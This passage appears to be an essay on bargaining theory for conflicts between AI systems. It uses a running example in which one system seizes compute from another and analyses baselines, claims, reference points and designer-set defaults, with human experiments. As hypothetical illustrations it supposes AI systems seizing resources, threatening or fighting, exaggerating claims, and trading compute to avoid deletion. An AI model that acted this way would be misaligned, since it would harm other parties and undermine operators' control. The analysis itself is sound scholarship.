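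The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a less rigid policy: accept an unfair demand just rarely enough that whoever makes it doesn't gain by doing so. Suppose Alice can offer Bob any part of $10, and both get nothing if he refuses. Bob thinks $5 is fair, but Alice offers $4, which would leave her $6. If he accepts slightly less than five sixths of the time, Alice averages slightly less than $5, so she would have done better to offer $5. Bob still gets $4 most of the time.

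The same method would make most games of Chicken safe. Suppose a driver gets 5 by going straight while the other swerves, a fair arrangement is worth 2 to each, and a crash is worth −100 to each. If one driver commits to going straight, the other can make that commitment unprofitable by swerving only 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 1.85 (0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100), which is less than the 2 from the fair arrangement.

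In Chicken, a small chance of refusal is enough to make a threat unprofitable because a crash is terrible for the threatener too. Alice has to refuse Bob far more often. Bob uses the threat point to demand a deal worth 26 to him, and he still gets 9 if he carries out the harm. If Alice regards his ROSE value of 10 as fair, she has to refuse at least 94% of the time to keep the threat unprofitable. Each refusal could leave her with −20, compared with −3 if she gave in. If Bob got as much from carrying out the threat as from the fair deal, she could never give in.

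Such a policy is worthwhile only if it prevents most threats from being made. For that, Bob has to learn of the policy and believe it before he commits himself. He also needs to know what Alice considers fair, and she needs to know his payoffs to work out how often to refuse. If she knows nothing about them, supporters of the policy advise her to refuse every time.

Alice also has to recognise disguised threats. Under this policy, a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that rolled onto the road by accident, but not one that somebody pushed there to make drivers swerve. That gives a threatener a reason to make its boulders look like accidents. A company can do something similar by deliberately sending a representative who really has no authority to change an offer. The other side might have to inspect how an AI agent was built to find out whether someone made it stubborn on purpose.

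DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he considers common arguments for that view overconfident and thinks they lead people to undervalue technical work on preventing conflict between AI systems. His criticism seems right for policies of refusing to give in to threats. Such a policy can deter a threatener that checks it before committing, but if both systems commit without seeing each other's policies, refusal leads to the threat being carried out.

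## The outcome had the parties never interacted

A party that refuses to give in to threats needs a rough idea of where it would stand without them. One candidate is the non-interaction baseline, which is what each party would have had if the two had never affected one another. In the compute example, this baseline leaves out A's seizure, so the fallback is 60 and 40 and the deal is 70 and 50. Neither system can improve its position by arming or by threatening serious harm if the talks fail, because the baseline assumes the two never interacted.

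Most of the argument about this baseline comes from contractarian philosophy, which derives moral or political rules from what people would agree to. Every such theory has to describe people's situation before they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that bargaining theorists call this initial situation the "no agreement position", so philosophers who argue about the state of nature are also arguing about the fallback.

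### Two islands, then one

The economist James Buchanan begins with parties that have never interacted but does not use that situation as their fallback. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter published online by Econlib, he imagines two people on separate islands. Each works as much as he likes, and neither needs property rights because nobody else is there to take anything.

Buchanan then puts both people on one island. Even if they are peaceful, each is worse off than before because they now draw on the same scarce resources. In his illustration, one spends 6 units of effort to get 10 units of bananas, and the other spends 5 to get 12. Each soon sees that he could steal the other's stored bananas instead of picking his own, and that he has to guard what he has. They end up stealing and guarding at levels where neither can gain by changing his behaviour alone. Buchanan calls the result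 the natural distribution, a term he takes from Winston Bush.

Both people would gain by disarming, and Buchanan measures those gains relative to the natural distribution. In his view, the rule that each person keeps what he produces has no special status before a contract. The two might choose that rule because it is simple, but only if both prefer it to raiding. A poor producer who is a good thief will want some goods handed over before he agrees to it. In the extreme case, the contract is close to slavery, with the weak agreeing to work for the strong in return for slightly more than bare subsistence.

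Many disarmament deals would benefit both people, and Buchanan does not say which one they would choose. Adding Nash's solution to the model would select one, but it would also change how people behave before the contract. A raid that leaves the raider one unit worse off and the victim three units worse off is irrational if no contract will follow, but it benefits a raider who expects to split the gains from a contract. The natural distribution therefore moves towards the threat point once people foresee the bargain, so it is not an independent baseline for judging the contract.

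### Gauthier's argument against a coerced start

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, rejects both the natural distribution and the threat point as starting points for bargaining. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, sets out Gauthier's argument against Buchanan. A deal is useful only if the parties will keep it. When they bargain from the natural distribution, the better raider can end up with more than it produced, so the other party has to give up some of its own goods. Its only reason to do so is the prospect of renewed raiding. But raiding is wasteful and nobody would benefit from returning to it, so the threat is unreal. Giving up the goods also encourages others to raid before they bargain. Gauthier concludes that rational parties will keep only agreements bargained from a starting point free of coercion.

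Whether the threat is empty depends on how well the stronger side does by raiding. Suppose A and B get 60 and 40 units a year when they leave each other alone, and ignore the 20 that cooperation would add. Raiding and guarding use up 8 units on each side, and the raids move 3 units from B to A overall. The natural distribution is then 55 and 29. If the systems disarm and split the 16 units they save, A gets 63 and B gets 37, so B in effect gives A 3 units a year. If B stops giving them, A still has 60 units and would have only 55 if it went back to raiding, so Gauthier is right that the threat is empty in this case.

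If the raids instead move 10 units to A, the natural distribution is 62 and 22, and the deal is 70 and 30. If B stopped paying, A would have 60 units without raiding and 62 with raiding, so its threat to raid is credible, and A now corresponds to Buchanan's good thief. B might be able to lower its payment from 10 units, but not below 2.

Buchanan's slave contract is a harder test, in which masters have to pay for guards and weapons to keep their slaves working. They could save that money if the slaves promised to go on serving voluntarily, but the slaves would have no reason to keep the promise once the guards had gone. Gauthier claims only that cooperation that starts from coercion tends to be unstable and depends on ideologies, entrenched historical factors and differences in technology. That is a good argument about rough equals who cannot bind themselves, but it is much less reassuring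 about AI systems, because one of them may have far better technology and because binding commitments could keep B's payments going after A had disarmed. The parties in the Econlib chapter also hire an outside enforcer, which Buchanan compares to the umpire in a game of marbles, and such an enforcer could uphold a coerced deal as firmly as a fair one.

### What the proviso forbids

Ruling out coercion does not determine what each party starts with, so Gauthier adds a condition he calls the proviso. It comes from John Locke's view that a person may take land from the commons only if "enough, and as good" remains for others. Gauthier extends it from acquiring land to all dealings between people who hope to cooperate. As quoted in *Right constraints* (Lehning, 1990), the proviso forbids "bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". A party may still worsen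 another's situation if it must do so to avoid worsening its own.

Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, define "better" and "worse" as the proviso uses them. A worsens B's situation if B would be better off in A's absence. A betters its own situation through B if A prefers what it gets to what it would have had in B's absence. The seizure violates the proviso because A has 70 units instead of 60 and B has 30 instead of 40.

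Hubin and Lambeth also object to the exception for avoiding one's own loss. As stated, it would let A destroy 30 of B's units to save one of its own. They would also require proportionality.

The proviso allows harm that doesn't benefit whoever causes it. In Gauthier's example, a fisherman dumps waste in a river and kills fish downstream. He would have dumped it even if nobody lived downstream, so he has not gained from his neighbour's presence. But he can gain from the harm if the two later bargain. Suppose A accidentally destroys 10 of B's original 40 units and gains nothing by it. If they bargain from what is left, the fallback is (60, 30) and A gets 75 units instead of 70, so it profits from the accident. To respect the proviso, they would have to bargain as if the accident had never happened.

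Gauthier also distinguishes worsening someone's situation from failing to improve it. For example, a drowning man would pay up to $10,000 to be saved, and a woman with a boat would spend $100 on the trip. Had they never met, he would have drowned. The surplus from the rescue is $9,900, and an equal split sets the price at $5,050. This is not extortion in the sense used here, since she has a reason to stay ashore anyway, though many people would call it exploitation. If she had pushed him in, he would be safe on the beach in the baseline, and she could not charge him for getting back there.

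The non-interaction baseline stops a party from creating a need in another party and profiting from it, but still lets a party profit from a need it did not create. For example, an AI system that had the only fix for a fault in another system's software could charge a great deal for it.

### No contact or no agreement

One objection to this fallback is that the parties cannot undo their interaction if talks fail. The relevant comparison therefore seems to be with what would happen without an agreement, rather than with what would have happened had they never interacted.

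There is no good answer to this if the baseline is meant as a forecast, so its defenders have to show that both parties have reason to adopt it as a standard. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, treats the choice of a standard as a coordination problem. In his simplest version, two people each pick one of two standards of fairness, each of which favours a different person. If they pick the same one, the person it favours gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they pick different ones, both get nothing. People in this position tend to settle on whichever standard stands out, often the one their society already uses.

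Koons then examines an argument that rational people would choose a baseline without coercion. If they use that baseline, raiding does not improve anyone's deal, so both leave each other alone and get 3. If they measure gains from a state of conflict instead, raiding improves the raider's deal:

| Payoffs (first, second) | Second raids | Second does not raid |
|---|---|---|
| First raids | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
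| First does not raid | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Each person does better by raiding, whatever the other does, so both raid and end up with 2. Both would get 3 under the no-coercion baseline, so they should agree on it in advance.

Koons thinks this argument fails because a conflict baseline can be hypothetical too. It could be how each party would do in a struggle if neither had spent anything on weapons or defences, counting only their natural strengths and weaknesses. Arming would then gain them nothing. Suppose A and B would be evenly matched in such a struggle, and it would leave 60 units. The fallback is then 30 each and the deal is 60 each. The non-interaction baseline gives A 70 and B 50, so A prefers that baseline and B prefers the conflict one. Both rules avoid the waste of an arms race, so waste cannot be the reason to choose between them.

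Koons's alternative is harder to apply to AI systems than to people. A person has a body and talents apart from any weapons he buys, but all of an AI system's abilities come from its developers. The same training that makes a system good at fixing software also makes it good at breaking into it, and it is unclear which part of that training to subtract.

The presence of a third party can let weaker parties insist on the non-interaction baseline in practice. Koons imagines one person who is strong but unproductive and two who are weak but productive. With a baseline free of coercion, the strong person gets 2 and the others get 3 each. With a conflict baseline, the strong person gets 3 and the others get 1 each. If the three cannot agree, the two weak people get 2 each by working together, and the strong person gets nothing. The pair can therefore refuse the conflict baseline, since it would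 give them less than working alone together, and the strong person has to give way.

Koons draws a narrower conclusion from this example, that nobody can demand so much that the others would do better without him. He treats this as a limit on demands, not as a new baseline. He also expects the baseline to matter less as more parties join, because each can then claim little more than its own participation adds. Neither point helps B against A when they are the only two systems.

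### Who pays for refusing unfair deals

Gauthier expects rational people to turn down any arrangement that gives them less than a fair share, which he calls narrow compliance. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman point out that refusals discourage unfair demands, which benefits everyone, including people who never refuse. Each person can therefore do better by accepting any offer that beats no deal and letting others do the refusing.

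Koons turns their point into a prisoner's dilemma. If two people both refuse unfair deals, they get 2 each, and if neither refuses, they get 1 each. If only one refuses, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each person does better by not refusing, whatever the other does, so neither will refuse.

His solution is for people who insist on fairness to refuse to deal with anyone who does not. In the revised game, two refusers get 3 each and two people who accept unfair deals get 2 each. If only one refuses, the refuser gets 0 and the other gets 1. A refuser paired with another refuser no longer gains by switching to accepting unfair deals. But if both people accept unfair deals, neither would gain by being the only one to refuse, so several people have to start refusing at once.

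AI systems that could read each other's policies might find this easier to arrange than people do. They would also need to agree on what counts as fair. Two groups with slightly different baselines could each treat the other as unfair and shut it out, losing the gains from cooperation that the policy was meant to protect.

### Terms that nobody accepted

Even if everyone agrees on what A and B would have had without each other, it is unclear why A should accept terms based on it. A and B never met as strangers holding 60 and 40 units, so the terms rest on what they would have agreed to if they had. They would have agreed to different terms in other imaginary positions. If its developers had been about to delete A, it might have given up half its compute to keep running for another day, but nobody thinks that A owes anyone half its compute now. A defender of the baseline has to explain why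 the first imaginary bargain is binding and the second is not.

One could reply that following the hypothetical terms brings the parties as close as they can get to a voluntary association. That should appeal to anyone who values voluntary dealings, but it gives a system that cares only about compute no reason to follow the terms.

A more practical reply is that a system known for respecting the baseline will attract partners who would otherwise avoid it. This gives A a reason to use whatever standard its likely partners use, which may not be the non-interaction baseline, but no reason to be fair to a system with nothing to offer. As Torek explains, Gauthier holds that the proviso is rational only for people who expect to benefit from cooperating. If A could produce all 120 units alone, it would have no reason to give back what it took from B.

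Lehning suggests that Gauthier's theory would be stronger with two agreements, the first to settle each party's starting position and the second to divide the gains. The parties would then have agreed to the baseline. However, the first agreement also needs a fallback. A would want that fallback to be current holdings and B would not, so they would face the same disagreement again.

### When the counterfactual has one answer, several or none

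The philosopher John Rawls did not want to base people's shares on how much better off they are than if they had never belonged to their society. In Lehning's account, he did not think the comparison made sense. He seems right about a person who got her language, education and job from that society. But if A and B had no dealings before last week's seizure, and both trust the records of it, it is clear what they would have if they had never interacted. Without the seizure, A would have 60 units and B would have 40.

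A longer history can produce several answers. Suppose A once taught B a method of compressing data, and 10 of B's original 40 units came from using that method. Without the seizure B would have 40 units, but without any contact it would have 30. Hubin and Lambeth point out that Gauthier's test does not say how long an absence to imagine. They describe his starting point as the situation people would be in if they had never violated each other's rights. That would keep the lesson and remove the seizure, but it requires an account of rights, which the proviso was supposed to provide.

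The outcome without interaction also depends on what other parties would have done. Hubin and Lambeth imagine a cruel slave owner whose only neighbour is even crueller and would own the same slaves if the first owner did not exist. The slaves are better off than they would be in the first owner's absence, so by Gauthier's test he has not worsened their situation. Likewise, suppose a third AI system would have taken 15 of B's units if A had not taken 10. Without A, B would have 25 units, fewer than it has now, so A appears to have protected B.

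| What the imagined history leaves out | No-deal payoffs (A, B) | Nash deal (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seizure | 60, 40 | 70, 50 |
| All contact, including A's lesson | 60, 30 | 75, 45 |
| A itself, so that a third system takes 15 units from B | 60, 25 | 77.5, 42.5 |

Sometimes it is clear what each party would have had without the other, but they cannot both have it. Buchanan considers a world in which a scarce good falls on two people in fixed amounts, and Gauthier thinks each should keep what falls on him. Torek objects that if one person were absent, the other would have found that person's share lying on the ground. Taking it therefore leaves the taker no better off than he would be alone, so the proviso does not forbid it.

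The same problem arises if A and B discover 100 units of unowned compute. Without the other, each would have taken all of it, so the baseline is 100 units each. Even if they cooperate, they have only 120 units to share, so no deal can give both systems their baseline, and the Nash solution has no surplus to split.

Torek argues that working on an unowned resource does not entitle a person to everything it produces. If one person farms land that another would have farmed, the second can take enough of the crop to be as well off as she would have been alone, and the proviso requires no compensation.

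Two systems built by the same company can raise this problem even if neither has taken anything. Suppose the company has 100 units and assigns 55 to A and 45 to B. It might have given all 100 to either system if it had never built the other. If both systems exist but have no contact, the baseline is 55 for A and 45 for B, and the deal gives them 65 and 55. Anyone using this baseline therefore has to decide whether "never interacted" means that the other system doesn't exist or only that the two have no contact.

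This fallback may be undefined when one system exists only because of the other. Suppose B began as a copy of A. If A had never existed, neither would B, so B would have no payoff. Assigning it zero is not neutral, because that produces a fallback of (60, 0) and a deal of 90 and 30. Hubin and Lambeth raise the same difficulty about parents and children. If the comparison is with never having existed, parents would have to harm a child very badly before they counted as worsening its situation. Imagining a shorter absence avoids this but can be too strict, because the loser of any ordinary competition might have done better if the winner had been away that day.

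Shared training data is a smaller problem than one system having learned from the other's output, because public text used to train both systems would exist without either of them. When one system has learned from the other, its developers could in principle retrain it without that output and measure the difference, which nobody can do with a person's upbringing. Retraining would be expensive, though, and would not show what the developers would have used instead.

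### What the baseline rewards

The non-interaction baseline does not reward threats. The fallback stays at (60, 40) even if B builds a weapon that could wreck A's machines. B also gains nothing by retraining itself to enjoy hurting A.

This baseline rewards productive work better than one based on holdings at a past date. If B builds 10 new units that it would have built without the interaction, they count towards its fallback. The baseline also protects the baker who spent $1 on a loaf that only Alice wants, because he would still have the dollar if he had never met her. If the loaf is worth $3 to her, the surplus is $2. Splitting it evenly means she pays him $2, which leaves each of them $1 better off than if they had never met.

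Computing the baseline is much harder than counting current holdings. If the parties' only interaction was a recent seizure, reversing the transfer may be enough, but a long partnership requires modeling how each party would have developed without the other. The result is even harder to verify, because nobody can observe a history that did not happen. A and B could agree about every recorded event and still disagree about what B would have built alone. Both have a reason to exaggerate what they would have achieved and to discard records that suggest otherwise.

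Like current holdings, the baseline can lead to conflict because it doesn't depend on how strong the parties are now. If a fight would destroy only 10 of the 100 units, B would expect to get 54 and would rather attack than accept 50.

The baseline also doesn't allow for punishment. Suppose B takes back its 10 units and another 5 as a penalty. A then has 55 units and B has 45, so B is better off than it would have been without A, and A is worse off than it would have been without B, which the proviso seems to forbid. Hubin and Lambeth make the same complaint using the example of a bounty hunter who returns a wrongdoer to his victim for a fee. They suggest that Gauthier means the proviso for an ideal world in which everyone complies, but a system that has just lost 10 units is not in that world. Without a penalty, A can still expect to gain from a seizure. If there is a 50% chance that B can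 prove what happened, A gets 70 units when B succeeds and 80 when it fails, an average of 75, compared with 70 if it had left B alone.

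## Claims and reference points alongside the fallback

Under the Nash solution, A's seizure of 10 units can affect the deal only by changing the fallback. But what a party will have if talks fail can differ from what it is owed. A could admit that it owes B the 10 units and still have a fallback of 70. Since the 1980s, economists have developed bargaining rules that keep the fallback and add a second pair of payoffs to account for history. These may be the payoffs the parties claim, or those from an earlier arrangement that both accept as a starting point.

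### Claims that cannot all be paid

Chun and Thomson (1992), in *Bargaining problems with claims*, add a claims point to Nash's set of deals and fallback. The claims point lists what each party says it is owed, and no available deal can satisfy every claim. In their example, a company's industry has declined, so it can no longer honour all the commitments it made to its managers and workers in earlier negotiations. Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, mention the real case of United Airlines, which faced bankruptcy and negotiated temporary pay cuts in 2002 and 2003 that ranged from 29% for pilots to 9% for flight attendants.

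Suppose A and B once signed a contract to share 150 units of compute, 90 for A and 60 for B, but only 120 turn out to be available. If talks fail, each keeps what it holds now and can't use the other units it was promised, so the fallback is still (70, 30).

Chun and Thomson's proportional solution moves in a straight line from the fallback towards the claims and stops when nothing more is available. Each party therefore gets the same fraction of the gap between its fallback and its claim. The gaps are 20 units for A and 30 for B, or 50 in total. An agreement adds 20 units, which covers 40% of each gap:

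A: 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 78

B: 30 + 0.4 × 30 = 42

The Nash solution gives them 80 and 40. B does 2 units better with claims because its claim is further above what it holds.

The claim-egalitarian solution instead subtracts the same amount from each party's claim. The claims exceed the supply by 30 units, so each party loses 15 and the deal is 75 and 45. This rule requires a common unit for the two parties' losses. The proportional solution does not, because rescaling one party's payoffs rescales its fallback, its claim and its share of the deal in the same way.

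*Efficient solutions for bargaining problems with claims* (1994) points out that both rules can leave gains unused. Suppose B can't use more than 40 units. The proportional solution stops when B reaches that limit, with A at 76.7 units, and leaves 3.3 units that only A could use. The remedy is to keep increasing the share of whichever party can still gain, which would bring A to 80.

### A starting point that both sides accept

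Gupta and Livne (1988), in *Resolving a Conflict Situation with a Reference Outcome*, add a reference outcome that the parties could actually reach. It is better for both parties than conflict but leaves some gains unused, and they agree that the final deal should improve on it. A precedent or a non-binding interim agreement could serve as the reference outcome.

In the compute example, take conflict as the fallback, with payoffs of 24 and 36, and the division before the seizure, (60, 40), as the reference. The next step is to find the most each party could get without leaving the other worse off than in conflict. That is 84 units for A and 96 for B. The parties then move from the reference towards those best payoffs until they have allocated all 120 units. A's best payoff is 24 units above its reference and B's is 56 above, a total of 80. Only 20 units remain to be shared, so each party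 gets a quarter of its gap:

A: 60 + 6 = 66

B: 40 + 14 = 54

Bargaining from conflict alone would reverse the shares, giving 54 to A and 66 to B. The fallback still affects the result when there is a reference point, though. If the parties split the surplus over the reference point (60, 40) equally, A would get 70 and B would get 50. B gets 54 instead because it would do better than A in a fight. B's strength lowers the most A can hope for, and A's weakness raises the most B can hope for.

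Current holdings of (70, 30) could not be the reference here, because they give B only 30 units and B expects 36 from a fight. If current holdings were the fallback, the earlier division could not be the reference, because it gives A 60 units and A already has 70. So if two systems keep current holdings as their fallback, an earlier division that favoured B can be a claim but not a reference.

Balakrishnan, Gómez and Vohra (2011), in *The Tempered Aspirations solution for bargaining problems with a reference point*, reverse the two roles, so the parties start from the conflict outcome and the reference point limits what they can aspire to. A can hope for at most 80 units if B must get at least its reference payoff of 40, and B can hope for at most 60 if A must get at least 60. Moving from the conflict outcome of (24, 36) towards (80, 60) produces the same deal, 66 for A and 54 for B. Some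 algebra shows that the two rules always agree when two parties divide a fixed total of transferable payoffs.

The Gupta–Livne and tempered aspirations solutions can differ when a party is risk-averse. In the earlier tariff example, where the candidate country's payoff is the square root of the tariff, suppose the reference is worth 0.5 to each side. The first solution then sets a tariff of about 0.38, and the second about 0.36. *Between anchors and aspirations* presents a family of rules in which a reference can shift the starting point, the parties' aspirations, or both.

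A reference point can also come from the bargaining problem itself, and Carmen Herrero's *Endogenous reference points and the adjusted proportional solution for bargaining problems* modifies the proportional solution to use one. One natural choice is what would be left for each party after the other's claim is met in full. With claims of (90, 60), that leaves 60 units for A and 30 for B, but B can already expect 36 from conflict, so the starting point would be (60, 36). Moving from there towards the claims gives 73.3 units to A and 46.7 to B. Starting from the conflict outcome instead would give them 68 and 52.

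### When an unused option changes the deal

The proportional and Gupta–Livne solutions differ on Nash's fourth condition, that removing options the parties would not have chosen should leave the deal unchanged. The proportional solution satisfies it as long as the fallback and the claims stay the same, because the line from the fallback to the claims is then unchanged and the original deal on that line is still available.

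The Gupta–Livne solution does not. Suppose B can use at most 60 units. The deal of 66 and 54 is still possible, but B's best payoff falls from 96 to 60, so the parties now move from (60, 40) towards (84, 60). A gets 70.9 units and B gets 49.1, so losing options it was never going to take leaves B almost 5 units worse off.

The same example in reverse shows that extra options can hurt a party. If B extends its capacity from 60 units to 96, A loses almost 5 units, even though B never needs the extra capacity. Under the proportional solution, adding possible deals never leaves either party worse off, provided that the fallback and the claims don't change. This seems to be an advantage for AI systems, which could otherwise gain by building capacity only to raise the most they could get.

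In *Reference functions and solutions to bargaining problems with and without claims*, Gerber studies versions of Nash's condition that depend on a summary of the problem's essential features. If that summary includes each party's best payoff, removing other options does not change the Gupta–Livne deal. Whether unused options should count then depends on what belongs in the summary.

### Experiments with a pay cut

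Gächter and Riedl tested whether claims matter when they have no effect on the fallback. They paired 90 students in Vienna as the heads of two departments in an imaginary firm. Whoever did better in a 16-question general knowledge quiz earned a claim to a salary of 1,660 points, and the other earned a claim to 830. Each pair then rolled two dice, with a 1 in 12 chance that the firm would pay these salaries. Otherwise, it cut the budget from 2,490 points to 2,050, worth about €15, and the two had 15 minutes to agree on a division. They could exchange proposals and messages, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

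The fallback was therefore zero for both, and they had equal power. If they valued points equally, the Nash solution would split the budget in half, which is how people almost always divide it in such experiments when nobody has a claim. The proportional solution would give two thirds to the better performer.

The better performers got 60.5% on average when the pair agreed. The most common deal was the proportional one, and only 11% of agreements were equal splits. Before the talks, Gächter and Riedl asked each player what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. The better performers said they should get 64.0%, and the weaker performers said 61.6%, so even the players who stood to lose largely accepted the claims. Of the 28 messages about fairness that the weaker performers sent, 13 argued for an unequal split based on performance.

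Gächter and Riedl later varied the size of the claims in *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims* (2006). The budget was again 2,050, and 28 pairs bargained with claims of 1,980 and 510 points, while 12 pairs had claims of 1,640 and 850. A separate group of 59 students did not bargain but read about one of the two cases and said what division would be fair.

| Claims | Fair share for the better performer, according to outsiders | Proportional solution | Average share in agreements |
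|---|---|---|---|
| 1,640 and 850 | 65.2% | 65.9% | 57.3% |
| 1,980 and 510 | 75.4% | 79.5% | 58.5% |

The larger claim raised the share that outsiders considered fair by 10 percentage points but barely changed the average deal. Players with a claim of 510 points got about 850 when they reached an agreement, more than the firm had promised them. Claims had some effect, since every agreement in a comparison group without claims was an equal split. But a player who can leave both sides with nothing can evidently avoid some of the consequences of a weak claim.

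Claims had no clear effect on how often talks failed. In the first experiment, 7 of the 44 pairs that bargained for real money (16%) failed to agree, a rate Gächter and Riedl describe as in line with earlier bargaining experiments. In the second, 6 of 28 pairs (21%) failed to agree with the more unequal claims, and 3 of 12 (25%) with the less unequal ones.

Disagreement about what the claims justified slowed the talks. Pairs that agreed took 737 seconds on average when the better performer thought a larger share was fair than the partner did, and 435 seconds otherwise. Pairs that failed to agree had also started further apart, with first offers that differed by about 28 percentage points, compared with 14 for pairs that agreed. Including failures, the better performers in the first experiment averaged 50.9% of the budget, barely more than an equal split.

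### Adding the power to commit

*On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game* (Bolton and Karagözoğlu, 2016) combined a claim with a binding commitment. In the experiment, 86 pairs of students in the United States learned that their imaginary firm had previously given 75% of the salary budget to the better performer. Each pair then had to divide a smaller budget under one of three procedures, and would get nothing if they failed.

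| Procedure | Average share for the better performer | Failed talks |
|---|---|---|
| Free negotiation | 55% | 1 of 29 |
| Free negotiation, with the option of a binding final offer | 60% | 0 of 29 |
| A single binding offer from the better performer | 64% | 2 of 28 |

In the second version, only three of the better performers used the final-offer option, but its availability led partners to make more generous counter-offers. When the better performer made the opening offer, the partner's counter-offer gave the better performer 54% of the budget on average, up from 45% without the option. The option had little effect on opening offers or on what people considered fair.

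The precedent may also have made unequal offers easier to accept. Participants rejected 7% of the single binding offers. In an earlier experiment by John List and Todd Cherry, players also earned their roles but had no such precedent, and they rejected between 31% and 44% of demands for more than half. The experiments differed in other ways, so the precedent may not explain the whole gap.

Bolton and Karagözoğlu suggest that each side would rather get nothing than accept less than the other's preferred division would give it. That minimum is half for the better performer and a quarter for most partners. If both valued points equally, the Nash solution would then give the better performer 62.5%. Better performers got only 55% in free negotiation, so the model fits that result only with differences in risk aversion or a good many partners who refuse less than half.

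### A record of past seizures

B can use claims to object to the seizure without assuming that A would return the units if talks failed. If the two systems signed their contract before the seizure, taking units from B doesn't increase A's claim, so A gains less by taking them.

Suppose the contract entitles A to three units for every two that B gets. Before the seizure, each holds an amount in that proportion, so the proportional solution gives them 72 and 48 whatever the total of their claims. The total matters after the seizure, when they hold 70 and 30:

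| Claims (A, B) | Deal after the seizure (A, B) | A's gain from the seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 72, 48 | 72, 48 | 0 |
| 78, 52 | 75.3, 44.7 | 3.3 |
| 90, 60 | 78, 42 | 6 |
| 180, 120 | 81, 39 | 9 |

Under the Nash solution, A would gain 10 units. Claims that fit the available supply remove that gain entirely, as Gauthier intended his proviso against gaining from harm to do. The protection weakens as the claims grow, because an agreement covers a smaller share of the gap between what the parties hold and what they claim. Neither a cut-off date nor claims of 72 and 48 can stop A from walking away once it holds more than 72 units.

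Exaggeration is therefore a serious problem. With the original claims of 90 and 60, B could raise its claim to 90 and get 45 units instead of 42. Unlike a raid or a weapon, a larger claim uses no compute. A would respond by raising its own claim, and if both kept raising their claims at the same pace, the deal would approach the Nash solution of 80 and 40. Neither could fall below its current holdings, but A would once again keep the full reward for its seizure.

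The parties could agree to ignore any part of a claim that can't be met even if the other side gets only its fallback. That would limit A's claim to 90 units and B's to 50. Each claim would then be 20 units above what the party holds, and the deal would again be 80 and 40. The limit makes larger claims pointless, but if both parties claim the maximum, their claims no longer provide any information about the past.

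The participants in the experiments could not exaggerate their claims, because a quiz and the firm's pay policy fixed them. AI systems would also need a way to prevent exaggeration. A contract that both have signed is easy to check, and a trusted third party's record of who controlled which machines could show that A took 10 units. A log that B kept itself is weaker evidence, because a timestamp can prove when B wrote an entry but not that the entry is true. A claim to compensation for work that B would have done with the stolen units would be as hard to verify as the non-interaction baseline.

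Even a perfect record can create bad incentives. If contracts determine later claims, a system has a reason to demand generous terms for supplies it doesn't expect to arrive. A could ask for most of the output of a data centre that it knows nobody will build, then use the promise to claim compute that does exist.

A system also needs a reason to respect a valid claim. The students seem to have felt some obligation to do so, but a system that cares only about compute would not. Such a system might still follow the claims if it expected the other system to insist on them, as in a possession convention. Both systems would then use the contract to predict the division.

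### A reference that one side can outgrow

Keeping conflict as the fallback but using an earlier division as the reference point protects A against some threats. If B could make a war 10 units worse for A, A would lose 5 units in the Nash deal based on conflict, but only 0.7 units under the Gupta–Livne solution with (60, 40) as the reference point. The Gupta–Livne solution would give A at least the 60 units it had before the seizure, however bad the war became.

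That protection lasts only while B also prefers the reference to conflict. If B's chance of winning rose to two thirds, it would expect 40 units from a fight, the same as its reference payoff, and the deal would give it 55. If its chance were slightly higher still, B could reject the reference and insist on bargaining from conflict alone, which would give it about 70. A small improvement in B's strength, or a convincing bluff, could therefore gain it about 15 units.

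A could try to avoid this jump by offering B a better reference. If B's chance of winning were 0.7, bargaining from conflict would leave A with 48 units, while a reference of (57, 43) would leave A with about 62, so A would prefer to offer that reference. But B could then hold out for an even better one, and the reference would depend on their relative strength instead of on what they had before the seizure.

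## A default set by the designers

A reference point that depends on the parties' strength can change whenever their strength does. The designers could instead decide, before the systems meet, what happens if talks fail. In the compute example, this default gives each system 40 units, so the deal is 60 each, however much A has seized. But A holds 70 units and B holds 30, so if the talks fail, someone has to take 30 units from A, give 10 of them to B and leave the other 20 idle.

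### Four forms of default

| Default | No-deal payoffs (A, B) | Nash deal (A, B) | What enforcement requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed division | 40, 40 | 60, 60 | Taking 30 units from A |
| Lottery over who decides | 50, 50 on average | 60, 60 | Stopping the loser from fighting |
| Return to a recorded state | 60, 40 | 70, 50 | Giving B back its 10 units |
| Arbiter's ruling | 55, 45, if both expect that | 65, 55 | Carrying out the ruling |

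A fixed division needs an enforcer, and that has to be whoever controls the machines. For rented compute, that is the cloud provider. If A runs its own hardware and can defend it, nobody may be able to enforce the division.

In a lottery, a random draw decides which system divides the 100 units that exist without cooperation, and the winner presumably keeps them all. Both systems have to trust the draw, and the loser has the same reason to fight as after a lottery over an indivisible prize.

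To return to a recorded state, an operator with reliable logs can put A back at 60 units and B at 40. The operator could also restore an earlier copy of A. This would remove anything A had since learned from B, but it could not recover data that A had already sent elsewhere.

An arbiter rules after the talks fail, so each system has to forecast the ruling during the talks. If A expects 65 units and B expects 57, their expectations total more than the 120 units an agreement would give them, so they will not settle. The arbiter also needs someone to carry out the ruling, such as a court or the operator of the machines.

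### Real defaults and trained assumptions

When talks fail, an operator may impose the default by moving the units, whatever the systems want, or developers may only train both systems to bargain as if this would happen. A trained assumption needs no operator, but it works only while both systems keep acting on it. If A could defend all 70 of its units, it would have been trained to accept a deal of 60 even though it could keep more by refusing. A might still accept if it expected B to insist on the equal split and did not want a fight, much as people follow a possession convention.

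A real default can also fail if one side has a better option. In the original example, A expects 24 units from a fight and B expects 36, so both prefer the default of 40. But once B's chance of winning passes two thirds, B expects more than 40 from a fight. Failed talks then lead to war, so the expected conflict outcome becomes the fallback again. At the threshold, B's share of the deal jumps from 60 to about 70.

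The designers might prevent this jump by giving each system its 40 units during the talks rather than after they end. War would then be an outside option, which should matter only if it is better than the deal. A war would leave only 60 units, so B can't expect to get more than that by fighting. It is unclear whether AI systems would bargain as the people in Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's experiment did.

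### One machine with two owners

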